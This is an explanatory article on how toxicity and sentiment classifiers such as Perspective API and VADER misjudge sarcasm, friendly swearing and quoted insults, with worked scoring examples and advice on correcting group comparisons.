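# How toxicity and sentiment classifiers misread irony, sarcasm and offence, and how to compare groups despite it

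## What the classifiers measure and what a group comparison asks of them

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores a text by estimating how likely readers are to find it rude, and a sentiment classifier scores how positive or negative the wording is. Researchers, journalists and platforms use both to compare groups of people, since nobody can read millions of posts. In 2017 the magazine Wired ranked American states and towns by how toxic their residents' online comments were. Disqus, whose software runs the comment sections of thousands of websites, scored 92 million comments from January 2016 to April 2017 with Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Vermont had the highest share of comments rated toxic, at 12.2 percent, and neighbouring New Hampshire the lowest, at 4.7 percent, the local news site VTDigger reported.

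A reader of that ranking will conclude that Vermonters are rude online more than two and a half times as often as the people across the river. That conclusion holds only if people would call most of the comments Perspective flagged rude, and if its mistakes fall about equally on both states. The comments also have to represent the state's people, and the ranking looks unreliable on that point. GeekWire noted that in Park Forest, Illinois, which ranked as the most toxic city, 34 percent of comments were hostile, and two authors had written 99 percent of those. In Vermont Public's *Making Sense Of Data In The News* (2017), Jessamyn West, a Vermont librarian who once ran operations at the forum MetaFilter, pointed out that a state of 600,000 people often tops fifty-state rankings just because it is small. If commenting were proportional to population, Vermont would have supplied very roughly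 170,000 of the comments but only about 3,700 of the two million authors. That many comments would give a stable percentage if each came from a different person, but with so few authors, a few dozen prolific and abusive ones could shift it by several points.

Differences in topic could also skew the comparison. West suggested that Vermonters might talk about social justice more than their neighbours do. In Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017), the test sentence "I am a gay black woman" scored 87 percent toxic and "People will die if they kill Obamacare" scored 95 percent. If topic raises scores in this way, the troll map might show where people discuss race, sexuality and health care. The evidence for this is mixed. According to InsideHook, the ranking counted a comment as toxic if it scored 0.9 or higher. The identity sentences for which Engadget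 printed scores ranged from 77 to 89 percent, so none of them would have counted on its own, but the Obamacare sentence would have. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Wired refused to release the data.

To deal with the topic problem, *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) compares Reddit, Twitter and YouTube using an equal number of comments from each platform on each news story, so that a quarrelsome story cannot weigh more on one platform than on another. Wired's ranking, by contrast, pooled whatever a state's residents had written, on sites as different as Infowars and the Wirecutter.

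The 0.9 threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic, is also a choice. VTDigger's staff ran a day of their own site's comments through Perspective's public demonstration page, and 15.3 percent scored above 0.5 while 1.8 percent scored above 0.9. They rightly called the test unscientific, since it covered one weekday on a site that moderates every comment, but the rate was more than eight times as high at the lower threshold. Whether Vermont would still lead New Hampshire at 0.5 is unknown.

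### Toxicity and sentiment are different quantities

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Perspective scores each comment from 0 to 1 by how similar it is to comments that people had called toxic, according to Google's launch post, *When computers learn to swear*. VADER, a common sentiment tool that uses a word list and a set of rules, instead scores wording from -1 for very negative to +1 for very positive.

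Sentiment and toxicity scores are not interchangeable. "My grandmother died this morning and I can't stop crying" is very negative but offends nobody, while "Best day of my life, those morons finally lost" is cheerful and rude. A group that posts a lot about illness or layoffs will have low sentiment scores without being hostile to anyone, so a researcher who reads those scores as hostility is mistaking what the group talks about for how it treats people. Conversely, a group with hardly any toxic posts may still be miserable.

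### Irony, sarcasm and offence

Verbal irony is a remark that expresses one evaluation and implies another. *An Eye-Tracking Investigation of Written Sarcasm Comprehension* gives the example of someone standing in the pouring rain who says the weather is great. The paper treats sarcasm as irony that targets a person, such as saying "You're early!" to a colleague who turns up half an hour late.

*Sarcasm use in Turkish* records that some scholars treat irony and sarcasm as interchangeable, some treat sarcasm as a kind of irony, and others keep the two apart. *A Survey on Automated Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* (Moores and Mago, 2022) defines sarcasm by a deliberate clash between surface sentiment and intended sentiment. This definition requires no personal target, so "Mondays are the best!!!!" qualifies. *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026), a test set of Turkish forum entries, uses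 a wider definition that includes rhetorical questions, feigned ignorance and absurd exaggeration wherever they carry a non-literal meaning. The narrow sense of sarcasm, irony aimed at a person or group, is the most useful for counting attacks because it excludes remarks with no victim, such as the complaint about Mondays.

Sarcasm in that sense can still be kind. *Sarcasm and emoticons* gives "That was silly" as an example of sarcastic praise, and Moores and Mago describe a player who loses a match and calls the winner horrible at the game. Judging a classifier therefore relies mainly on two terms. Hostile sarcasm is an attack worded politely, neutrally or as praise. A mock insult is rude wording that speaker and hearer both take as friendly or playful, whether or not it is strictly ironic.

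Whether a post is offensive depends on what it means in its setting, judged against a definition the researcher writes beforehand, such as "insults, demeans or threatens a person or a group". Metin and Keküllüoğlu had their annotators work out what a sarcastic entry was really asserting before deciding whether it was hateful, which is the right order. The definition also has to cover awkward cases, such as swearing at a broken printer or, as West mentions, talking about a slur rather than using it against someone.

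Four invented posts show how wording and intent come apart.

| Post | Setting | Wording | Intent | Offensive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're an idiot and nobody wants you here." (open insult) | Reply to a stranger | Rude | Hostile | Yes |
| "Another brilliant contribution. What would we do without you?" (hostile sarcasm) | Reply to a stranger's mistake | Praise | Hostile | Yes |
| "You jammy bastard, you got tickets! See you Friday, idiot." (mock insult) | Reply to an old friend | Rude | Friendly | No |
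| "Great explanation, thank you, this really helped." (plain praise) | Reply to a stranger | Praise | Friendly | No |

A program that judges by the words alone will group hostile sarcasm with plain praise and mock insults with open insults, and so get half the table wrong. Better training can fix only some of these errors. Moores and Mago give the example of "Way to go, Slugger", which is a compliment to a baseball player after a home run and a jeer after a strikeout. Any tool that sees only the text must give both remarks the same score and get one wrong, so telling them apart requires more context.

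People also have trouble identifying hate speech and sarcasm. Three native speakers independently labelled the Turkish entries, and their agreement was 0.755 for hate speech and 0.659 for sarcasm on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Counting the errors

Suppose trained readers have marked 100 posts from one group, 20 as offensive and 80 as harmless. Their judgements are the hand labels, the standard for evaluating the classifier. A toxicity classifier then scores the same posts and flags those above the threshold.

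| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive by hand label | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless by hand label | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The four harmless posts that the classifier flagged are false positives, a group that would include mock insults. The eight offensive posts that it missed are false negatives, which is how hostile sarcasm is usually misclassified. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of offensive posts that the classifier flags, here 12 of 20, or 60 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, here 4 of 80, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are offensive, here 12 of 16, or 75 percent.

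The true rate of offence in the group is 20 percent, but the classifier's count gives 16 percent. If it had flagged eight harmless posts instead of four, these would have cancelled out the eight offensive posts it missed. The count would then have been exactly 20 percent, even though the classifier would have misjudged sixteen of the hundred posts.

Precision is easy to misread because it changes with the true rate of offensive posts even when the classifier stays the same. In a politer group with 5 offensive posts in 100, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would produce 3 correct flags and nearly 5 wrong ones, and precision would drop from 75 percent to about 39. Precision measured on one collection of posts is therefore a poor guide to precision on another.

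Sensitivity also depends on how people phrase their attacks. Metin and Keküllüoğlu trained four classifiers on ordinary Turkish hate-speech data and tested them on 154 plainly worded hateful entries and 94 sarcastic ones. Sensitivity was between 0.66 and 0.82 on the plain entries and between 0.29 and 0.40 on the sarcastic ones. The researchers picked discussion titles where hostility was likely, so the set can't be used to estimate how common sarcastic hate is. Any of the four classifiers would count far fewer hateful entries from a sarcastic group than from an equally hateful but blunt one.

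### Flagging posts and measuring groups

Jigsaw offered Perspective as a tool to give commenters feedback, help moderators review comments and let readers filter what they see. Moderators can use the scores to read the highest-scoring posts first and dismiss false positives, which takes a few seconds each. Some rude posts slip through, but other users may report them. For this use, the scores only need to rank rude posts above harmless ones more often than not, so a score of 0.8 doesn't have to correspond to an 80 percent probability.

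Measurement takes away the moderator. Nobody reads the posts, so each error goes straight into the group's average or its flagged share. Researchers have used Perspective this way a good deal: among the 241 papers surveyed by Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, 50 applied it to measure online discourse, and some of those took the toxicity score as a gauge of hate speech or political incivility without saying that these are different things. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Gervais and colleagues on tweets by members of the US Congress. Against human coding of incivility, the best F1 that Perspective could reach at any threshold was 0.33. (F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one figure, with 1 as the maximum.)

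*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) shows most clearly that the two uses differ. It uses February 2019 transcripts from three American television programmes: PBS NewsHour, Rachel Maddow's show on MSNBC and Sean Hannity's on Fox. Pairs of raters scored 219 snippets of about 200 words each for incivility on a scale from 1 to 10, and Perspective scored the same snippets.

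| Programme | Mean human rating (1–10) | Mean Perspective score (0–1) | Uncivil turns per transcript, human | Turns per transcript at 0.5 or above, Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 7.09 | 0.33 | 4.53 | 6.18 |
| MSNBC | 4.97 | 0.15 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| PBS | 3.87 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1.41 |

As a flagging tool, Perspective raised few false alarms. Among the snippets that people rated civil to borderline, just one scored above 0.5, so a moderator would have wasted little time. But it scored PBS as more toxic than MSNBC, the reverse of the raters' ranking. The gap on the snippets is only 0.02, and although Hede and colleagues report it as significant, the confidence intervals overlap. The counts of flagged turns show the reversal more clearly. The snippets are not a representative sample of the programmes, because most were built around passages that a reader had picked out as notably civil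 or uncivil. They can still be used to compare Perspective with the raters, since both judged the same text.

Sarcasm was part of the cause. Maddow's mock-admiring monologue about the president "inventing" Fourth of July fireworks got 7.63 from the raters and 0.10 from Perspective. The rest came from errors too small for a moderator to notice. Hede and colleagues put 2,671 words from the programmes into neutral sentences such as "We wrote WORD on the page". Common, inoffensive words averaged 0.09, but 325 other inoffensive words, among them "children", "police" and "president", scored markedly higher while staying under 0.5 in every sentence. These errors don't matter at a threshold of 0.5, but they add up in an average and substantially inflate the score of a sober programme about crime and foreign wars.

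A group's average score also depends on how much toxicity each score represents, whereas a moderation queue depends only on the order of the scores. Wu and Resnick had crowdworkers label about 1,150 comments each from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. Among comments that Perspective scored at 0.5, the workers judged fewer than half toxic, but the share was higher on YouTube than on the other two platforms. Averaging the scores would therefore tend to understate YouTube's toxicity relative to the others. Then in May 2022 Perspective began to return much lower scores for many comments. A moderator working down from the highest scores might not have noticed, provided the order held. But Wu and Resnick's weekly toxicity estimates, which they had computed from raw scores, dropped at once on all three platforms, with no sign that the comments themselves had become less toxic.

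A comparison between groups is best done in an order that exposes such faults before publication. The researcher first writes down what counts as offence, including how to treat hostile sarcasm, mock insults and quoted abuse, and only then chooses a tool whose score comes close to that definition. (Perspective will be unavailable after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.) Next, the researcher looks for unequal error by asking how each group tends to insult, joke and swear, and whether the tool handles those habits equally well. Trained coders then label a sample of posts from each group by hand, and the researcher uses their labels to correct the groups' figures. The researcher reports the corrected figures beside the raw ones, along with the definition, the tool's version and the threshold.

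## How VADER scores a sarcastic post

Anyone can redo VADER's arithmetic with a pocket calculator, so it is the easiest tool for seeing where the scoring of a sarcastic post goes wrong. Each word on VADER's list has a number, rules adjust those numbers, and a formula converts their sum to a score from -1 to +1. C.J. Hutto and Eric Gilbert of the Georgia Institute of Technology published VADER in 2014, and researchers were still applying it to new data in 2026.

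### From words to a score

In *VADER*, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) combined older word lists with emoticons, slang and abbreviations such as LOL to get over 9,000 candidates. Ten paid raters scored each candidate from -4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and the average became its valence. "Good" has a valence of 1.9, "great" 3.1, "sucks" -1.5 and "horrible" -2.5. Hutto and Gilbert dropped candidates that averaged zero or on which the raters disagreed too much. According to sentibank's *VADER*, an entry in a catalogue of sentiment word lists, 7,517 candidates remained, about 4,200 of them negative.

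The raters saw each word alone, and the instructions asked for the score that "most other people" would choose. A word's valence therefore reflects its ordinary sense by design, and irony departs from that sense. The filter for disagreement was loose, removing only words whose ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 or more. A word rated +2 by six raters and -2 by four would have had a standard deviation of about 2 and entered the list as mildly positive, at 0.4.

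To write the rules, two experts read 800 strongly worded tweets and identified five patterns of emphasis and grammar. Thirty raters then scored variants of the same tweets, such as "Yay. Another good phone interview." with capitals or exclamation marks added. The constant in each rule is the average change in their ratings. *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, contains the version of VADER in NLTK, a Python library for processing language. Its constants mostly match those in the 2014 paper, and it includes some that the paper leaves out.

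| Rule | 2014 paper | NLTK code |
|---|---|---|
| Intensifier before the word ("very", "extremely") | Strengthens it by 0.293 | 0.293, slightly less if the intensifier is two or three words back |
| Word in capitals among words that are not | Strengthens it by 0.733 | 0.733 |
| Exclamation marks | 0.291 for the first, 0.215 for the second, 0.208 for the third | 0.292 each, up to four |
| Negation within the three words before | Reverses the sign, no figure given | Multiplies by -0.74 |
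| "But" | Halves what comes before, adds 50 percent to what comes after | The same |

The code also adds a little for repeated question marks and has a list of seven idioms with valences of their own.

The program adds up the adjusted valences to get a sum *s* and turns it into the compound score, which is the number most studies report:

compound = *s* / √(*s*² + 15)

Hutto and Gilbert illustrate VADER's "but" rule with the sentence "The food here is great, but the service is horrible". The rule cuts "great" from 3.1 to 1.55 and strengthens "horrible" from -2.5 to -3.75, so the sum is -2.2 and the compound score is -0.49. Without the rule, the sum would be +0.6 and the score +0.15, which would wrongly rate the sentence as positive.

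The formula does not divide by the number of words. A post with one "good" scores 0.44, one with two scores 0.70 and one with three scores 0.83, however much neutral text surrounds them. People who write long posts will therefore tend to get more extreme scores than people who make the same remarks in short posts.

To count posts as positive, neutral or negative, a researcher needs cut-offs, and the published advice conflicts. Hutto and Gilbert used -0.05 and +0.05, but the documentation of the standalone Python package, vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, lists -0.5 and +0.5 as typical. Recent studies use both. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI programs, uses 0.05, and *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 0.5. If a post has only one scored word, a valence of 0.2 is enough to make the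 post positive at 0.05. At 0.5 the word needs a valence of about 2.24, so "good" alone leaves a post neutral. The restaurant complaint above, which scores -0.49, is negative with the 0.05 cut-offs and neutral with the 0.5 cut-offs.

### A sarcastic thank-you

Rosenthal, Nakov and colleagues (2014) give this tweet as an example of sarcasm in *SemEval-2014 Task 9*: "Thanks manager for putting me on the schedule for Sunday". SemEval is a yearly contest in which research teams run their programs on the same language test. Human annotators marked the word "Thanks" as positive and the whole tweet as negative.

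"Thanks" is the only word in the tweet with a valence, 1.9, the same as "good". None of VADER's rules applies, so *s* is 1.9 and the compound score is 1.9 / √18.61, or +0.44. VADER wrongly classes the tweet as positive at the 0.05 cut-off and as neutral at 0.5.

Extra emphasis makes the error worse. If the worker had typed "THANKS" and ended with three exclamation marks, the capitals would add 0.733 and the punctuation 0.876, and the score would rise to +0.67. Every rule for emphasis pushes the score further in the direction it already has, although a reader may well take the emphasis as a further sign of sarcasm.

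To make the tweet negative, even at the 0.05 cut-off, the word list would have to give "Sunday" a valence of about -2.1, which is worse than "sucks". "See you Sunday" would then score -0.48. A working rule would be something like "reverse the thanks if the thing received is unwelcome", but whether a Sunday shift is unwelcome depends on the worker. Someone who had asked for the extra hours could post the same words sincerely.

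VADER's code contains one sarcastic phrase, "yeah right", with a valence of -2. However, it checks for idioms only when the word it is scoring is at least the fourth in the post (one-letter words don't count), and it matches them only in lower case. A post that opens "Yeah right, great plan" fails both conditions and scores above +0.6. Fixing the check would be easy, but it would catch only posts that use that phrase.

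### A swear word that strengthens praise

VADER scores "That was fucking great" correctly. Its code lists "fucking" as an intensifier, along with "effing", "frickin" and "hella", so here the swear word has no valence of its own and adds 0.293 to that of "great". The sum is 3.393 and the score is +0.66, compared with +0.62 for "That was great". A word-based tool can apply this rule because the word being strengthened shows whether the swearing is positive or negative.

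VADER can misread a post when the swear word itself is the praise. The idiom list gives "the shit" a valence of +3, so "This album is the shit" scores +0.61. "You're the shit" is also a compliment, but because "shit" is only the third word, the program never checks the idiom list and the word keeps its ordinary negative valence. A programmer could fix that bug. Mock insults are harder to fix. When someone calls an old friend a jammy bastard over some concert tickets, the post contains a negative word and nothing for it to strengthen. A correct rule would reverse the insult between friends, but the scoring function accepts only a single string of text, so a researcher who knew the two were friends could not enter that information.

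### An insult that the author condemns

VADER gives a score of -0.54 to this invented post: "My neighbour called her a 'horrible woman'. That is not how we talk to people here." The only word with a valence is "horrible", so the sum is -2.5. The "not" has no effect because the negation rule checks only the three words before "horrible". The neighbour's remark, "You horrible woman", also scores -0.54. A researcher who takes negative scores as a sign of hostility would count the person who objected as just as hostile as the person who gave the insult.

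VADER strips quotation marks before it looks a word up. A rule that kept them and ignored the valence of any word inside would bring this post to 0. But it would also ignore "great" in "my 'great' manager", where the quotation marks express contempt, and it would miss insults reported without quotation marks. It would also ignore an insult that the writer quotes in order to agree with it. The score should depend on whether the author endorses the quoted words, which no valence for "horrible" can encode.

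### How accurate VADER is

The figure most often quoted in VADER's favour comes from Hutto and Gilbert, who reported an F1 of 0.96 for sorting tweets into positive, neutral and negative, against 0.84 for individual human raters. They used 4,000 tweets from Twitter's public timeline and 200 that they wrote to test rules like VADER's. Twenty raters scored each tweet, and they took the average score as the correct answer.

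That test favours VADER over a single person for reasons that have little to do with understanding. If the twenty raters average 0.3 on a tweet, the tweet counts as positive, and a rater who sensibly called it neutral counts as wrong. Correlation with the group average does not depend on cut-offs, and on that measure VADER scored 0.881 and individual raters 0.888. VADER was about as good as one rater at estimating how strongly worded a random tweet was, which is still impressive for a word list. Hutto and Gilbert give no separate result for sarcastic tweets.

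Rosenthal and colleagues did test sarcasm separately, though not with VADER. They collected tweets tagged #sarcasm, removed the tag, and paid annotators to judge the sentiment and say whether each tweet was definitely, probably or not sarcastic. The annotators labelled 40 of the 86 tweets negative, 33 positive and 13 neutral. The contestants did not know which tweets came from this set. Each contestant's score was the average of the F1 for positive tweets and the F1 for negative tweets, out of 100.

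| Entry | Ordinary tweets | Sarcastic tweets |
|---|---|---|
| TeamX (best on ordinary tweets) | 70.96 | 56.50 |
| coooolll | 70.14 | 46.66 |
| NRC-Canada (best on sarcastic tweets) | 69.85 | 58.16 |
| Program that labels every tweet positive | 34.6 | 27.7 |

Of the 50 entries, 49 did worse on the sarcastic tweets, and the ten that scored best on ordinary tweets lost between 10 and 24 points. Some of that drop comes from the different mix of labels (see the bottom row). With only 86 sarcastic tweets, the size of any one entry's loss is uncertain, but it is hard to attribute losses in 49 of 50 entries to chance.

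The 33 positive labels are a reason not to score all sarcasm as negative. A program that recognised every tweet in this set as sarcastic and scored them all as negative would get more than half of them wrong, even though Rosenthal and colleagues write that sarcasm means the polarity should be flipped. Some of the positive labels may be mistakes by annotators who did not have the tag and took the tweet at face value. Others may reflect friendly sarcasm, or a rude remark meant as praise.

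More recent work has mostly moved towards neural networks, which weigh each word by the words around it. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), a study of app reviews, chose RoBERTa, one such network, over VADER, reasoning that context makes it more robust to negation and sarcasm. Shroff (2026), in *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, tested both on 5,000 Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative. VADER classified 70.1 percent correctly and RoBERTa 82.2 percent, but this was a test on reviews in general, not sarcastic ones specifically. Shroff also ran RoBERTa on 3,468 tweets labelled for sarcasm. Those tweets have no sentiment labels, so the test could measure only RoBERTa's confidence, which averaged 0.741 on sarcastic tweets and 0.770 on the rest.

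Shroff takes this as a reliable sign that the classifier's confidence scores reflect uncertainty about irony. The difference is statistically significant but too small to be of much use. Shroff's test statistic implies that a randomly chosen sarcastic tweet gets a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Sending low-confidence posts to a human reader would catch few more sarcastic ones than sending posts picked at random.

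*Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) compared VADER with three GPT models on Reddit comments. It also gave the GPT models the post that each comment was discussing, which VADER cannot use. Comparisons like this on general posts do not show how much of large language models' advantage over VADER would hold on sarcastic ones.

Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2026), in *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation*, use VADER but could not measure its accuracy because their posts had no sentiment labels. They read some of the posts instead and found misleading scores for sarcasm, quotations, medical vocabulary, mixed feelings, and calm reports of distressing events. VADER also had trouble with the scope of negation. This problem is easy to reproduce. VADER scores "Nobody thinks this is great" at +0.62 because "nobody" is not on its list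 of negations.

These errors hardly affect Sikosana and colleagues' index of how likely a post is to spread. The index gives the compound score and the post's length in characters the same weight, 0.1. For the tweet about the Sunday shift, length contributes 5.6 points and sentiment 0.04, so reversing the sign of the sentiment score would barely change the total. It is therefore unclear why the index includes sentiment.

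### When the errors cancel in an average

Most group comparisons use VADER's average over thousands of posts, and a common defence is that individual mistakes cancel out, which some do. If a careful reader scored every post on the same scale, VADER's average would equal the reader's average plus the average of VADER's errors. If the errors are as often too high as too low, and by similar amounts, they average out to roughly zero. With errors of typically 0.4 in either direction, the average over 10,000 posts would be off by only about 0.004.

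VADER's errors on sarcastic complaints are nearly all in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. Suppose the reader would score the tweet about the Sunday shift at -0.44. VADER's score of +0.44 is then 0.88 too high. If 5 posts in 100 are like that, the group's average is 0.044 too high, whether it has ten thousand posts or ten million.

Other errors can offset this. If the reader would score the post that condemns an insult as neutral, VADER's -0.54 is too low by 0.54, and about eight such posts in 100 would cancel the five sarcastic ones. But the number of people who quote insults does not depend on the number who thank their managers sarcastically, so the errors cancel only by chance and can stop cancelling when the topic changes.

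Errors that come from a group's choice of topics do not cancel either. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) ran VADER on 480 short texts written without emotion words, either to evoke an emotion or to be neutral. VADER responded to the vocabulary of the stories, such as "death" and "died" in accounts of medical failure, and "error" and "block" in neutral technical passages. Its typical scores for the different emotions were contrary to the emotions the texts were meant to evoke.

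A constant error does less harm when the researcher wants only a change or a difference. If a town is equally sarcastic every week, its average is wrong by the same amount each week, so the change from one week to the next is still correct. But sarcasm probably rises when people are annoyed. After a week of cancelled trains, more passengers will sarcastically thank the rail company for its wonderful service, and their posts will raise the average just as the town's mood drops. Similarly, two groups can be compared if they are equally sarcastic about equally bad things, but any difference in how they complain will bias the comparison. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026), which covers VADER and nine large language models among other tools, reports in its title an uneven error of this kind, and collecting more posts from men would not remove it.

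## How Perspective API scores sarcasm, swearing and insults

Jigsaw has not released the Perspective model, so nobody outside Google can trace a score back to particular words, as anyone can with VADER. But Jigsaw has published a lot about the ratings used to train Perspective, and outsiders have tested it on difficult sentences since 2017. This evidence explains why Perspective tends to score sarcastic attacks too low and friendly swearing too high.

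### How crowd ratings become a score

Perspective predicts how people would rate a comment. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, pieced together how it was built from Jigsaw's documentation, its public code and interviews. Paid workers on the Crowdflower platform read comments, some from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles, and rated each on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, and Jigsaw combined their answers into one label. The workers saw each comment on its own, without the comment it replied to. They also marked whether it was profane, sexually explicit, insulting, threatening or an attack on someone's identity, and Jigsaw used those marks to build separate scores.

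Part of this data is public. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that 5,000 workers rated, and about two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting service that closed in 2017.

The public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, but the workers' instructions called a comment toxic if it was rude "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". As Hartmann and colleagues point out, a comment needed only one of the two qualities to be labelled toxic. A worker could mark "Holy shit, well done!" as toxic for its language, although it would drive nobody away. Researchers who quote the public definition therefore describe something narrower than what the workers rated.

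The link between toxicity and leaving is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 field experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media.

The word "or" could in principle have helped with sarcasm, because a polite sneer that makes a newcomer give up fits the instructions without containing a rude word. But the worker had to recognise the sneer from the comment alone.

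Jigsaw's earlier models represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it, and a neural network learned which patterns went with toxic labels. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the replacement, a single model for many languages that reads text character by character. It has no fixed vocabulary, which helps it handle misspellings, emoji and sentences that mix languages. It outperformed strong competitors in Jigsaw's own tests, which included covert toxicity, meaning hostility without openly abusive words.

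The newly designed network is still trained to make its output match the labels as closely as possible. Words and phrases that often appeared in comments labelled toxic raise the score, and those that mostly appeared in harmless comments lower it.

Perspective scores each text in isolation, with no information about who is speaking to whom or what came before, and it may not use the whole text. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Talas and Hutchings as finding that the service scored only the first 501 characters, roughly 85 English words, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omits. Rieder and Skop, however, wrote that the service scored sections of longer passages separately. Researchers with long posts can test for a cutoff by adding an insult to the end of a long harmless text and checking whether the score changes. If it doesn't, a group that tends to put its insults at the end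 of long posts will look more polite than it is.

### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw's documentation, which a user quoted in a GitHub discussion, describes the score as the probability that a reader will perceive the comment as toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) gives the usual reading, which is that at 0.7, "7 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic".

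Rieder and Skop stress that the score does not measure severity. A mild insult that every reader recognises can outscore a veiled threat that most readers miss. A group averaging 0.4 is therefore not "twice as toxic" as a group averaging 0.2.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Few real forums look like that, so a score of 0.7 does not correspond to seven people in ten. Even if the score were exactly right for the balanced collection, so that 70 of every 100 comments scoring 0.7 were toxic, it would be too high for a forum where only 10 percent of comments are toxic. Toxic comments are a fifth as common there and harmless ones 1.8 times as common, so the 70 toxic comments become 14 and the 30 harmless ones become 54. Only 14 of 68 comments scoring 0.7, or about 21 percent, would be toxic. By the same arithmetic,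 half the comments scoring 0.9 would be toxic.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), the largest comparison of Perspective with ordinary readers, had similar results. The researchers collected comments from Twitter, Reddit and the forum 4chan between December 2019 and August 2020. They selected 107,620 across the whole range of Perspective scores, with extra comments from the ranges where a pilot had shown most disagreement. They paid 17,280 people in the United States to rate 20 comments each on a five-point scale, with five people rating each comment. A comment counted as toxic if its median rating was "moderately toxic" or higher.

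Kumar and colleagues report how often Perspective agreed with the raters in each range of scores, using a threshold of 0.75. Those figures imply the following shares, which omit the range from 0.7 to 0.8 because the threshold falls within it.

| Perspective score | Share of comments that raters judged toxic |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 7% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 10% |
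| 0.4 to 0.5 | 15% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 19% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 24% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 37% |
| 0.9 and above | 51% |

The scores put the comments in the right order, since the share that raters found toxic rises at every step, which helps a moderator who works down from the top. But the shares are far too low for a score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten readers would find a comment toxic. If each reader had an 85 percent chance of finding a comment toxic, at least three of five readers would do so about 97 percent of the time, but the raters did so for only 37 percent of the comments scored between 0.8 and 0.9. Some of this gap comes from the raters' scale, because a comment that most of them called "slightly toxic" counted as harmless, but that probably doesn't explain all of it.

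Researchers who count posts above a threshold have to choose one, and the advice varied. The GitHub user understood Jigsaw to recommend 0.7 for social scientists. Han and Tsvetkov's *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity* (2020) cites 0.8 as the threshold Perspective recommended for identifying bad language, and Coral, a comment system for news sites, made 0.8 its default. Hartmann and colleagues note that the published guidance applied to particular collections and tasks, and that many studies did not report their threshold. According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw also advised against using Perspective for fully automated moderation or judging people's character by their scores.

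### Why sarcasm scores low and friendly swearing scores high

If workers labelled 900 of the 1,000 rated comments containing a swear word as toxic, a model trained on those labels will probably learn to give a short comment with that word a high score, unless the other words strongly suggest that it isn't toxic. That score is reasonable for strangers arguing under a news story, but usually wrong for a group of friends who swear when they are pleased. The model has no information about which kind of conversation it is scoring.

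Motherboard's *Google's Anti-Bullying AI Mistakes Civility for Decency* (2017) reported that an early version of Perspective scored "This is awesome" at 3 percent for toxicity and "This is fucking awesome" at 98 percent. Motherboard attributed the gap to "fuck you" being more common in comment sections than "fuck yeah". VADER, a much cruder program, gets this kind of sentence right because it has a rule for intensifiers, while Perspective relied only on ratings. A Jigsaw spokesperson told Motherboard that the tool was a work in progress and that false positives were to be expected as it improved.

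Hostile sarcasm has the opposite problem. "Another brilliant contribution. What would we do without you?" uses words that mostly appear in harmless or grateful comments, so nothing in it pushes the score up. The labels probably made this worse. A worker who saw only that comment could reasonably have called it a compliment, and a model trained on that label would have learned to treat such comments as harmless.

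Perspective does poorly on politely worded hostility, including sarcasm. Motherboard found that "women are not as smart as men" scored 4 percent. Han and Tsvetkov selected posts that human annotators had marked as offensive to at least one minority group but that Perspective scored below 0.5. On average, these posts scored no higher than random Reddit comments. Because the posts were chosen for their low scores, the result does not show how often Perspective misses such attacks, but it does show that the misses generally score well below the threshold, so lowering it slightly would not be enough to catch them.

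*Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (Price et al., 2020) describes a collection of 44,000 comments that Jigsaw produced with the University of Oxford. The comments have separate labels for sarcasm, condescension, dismissiveness and hostility, among others. A sarcasm score would need labels like these. But Perspective had no production score for sarcasm when Hartmann and colleagues scored their archive in 2026. Its six scores were toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat.

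Jigsaw's researchers found that seeing the previous comment changed people's judgements, making some comments seem worse and others milder, but that adding this context did not improve the classifiers they tested. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that people judged a higher share of comments toxic when they could see the context. Labels from people who see isolated comments therefore probably undercount offence, and a classifier that agrees closely with those labels can miss the same offence.

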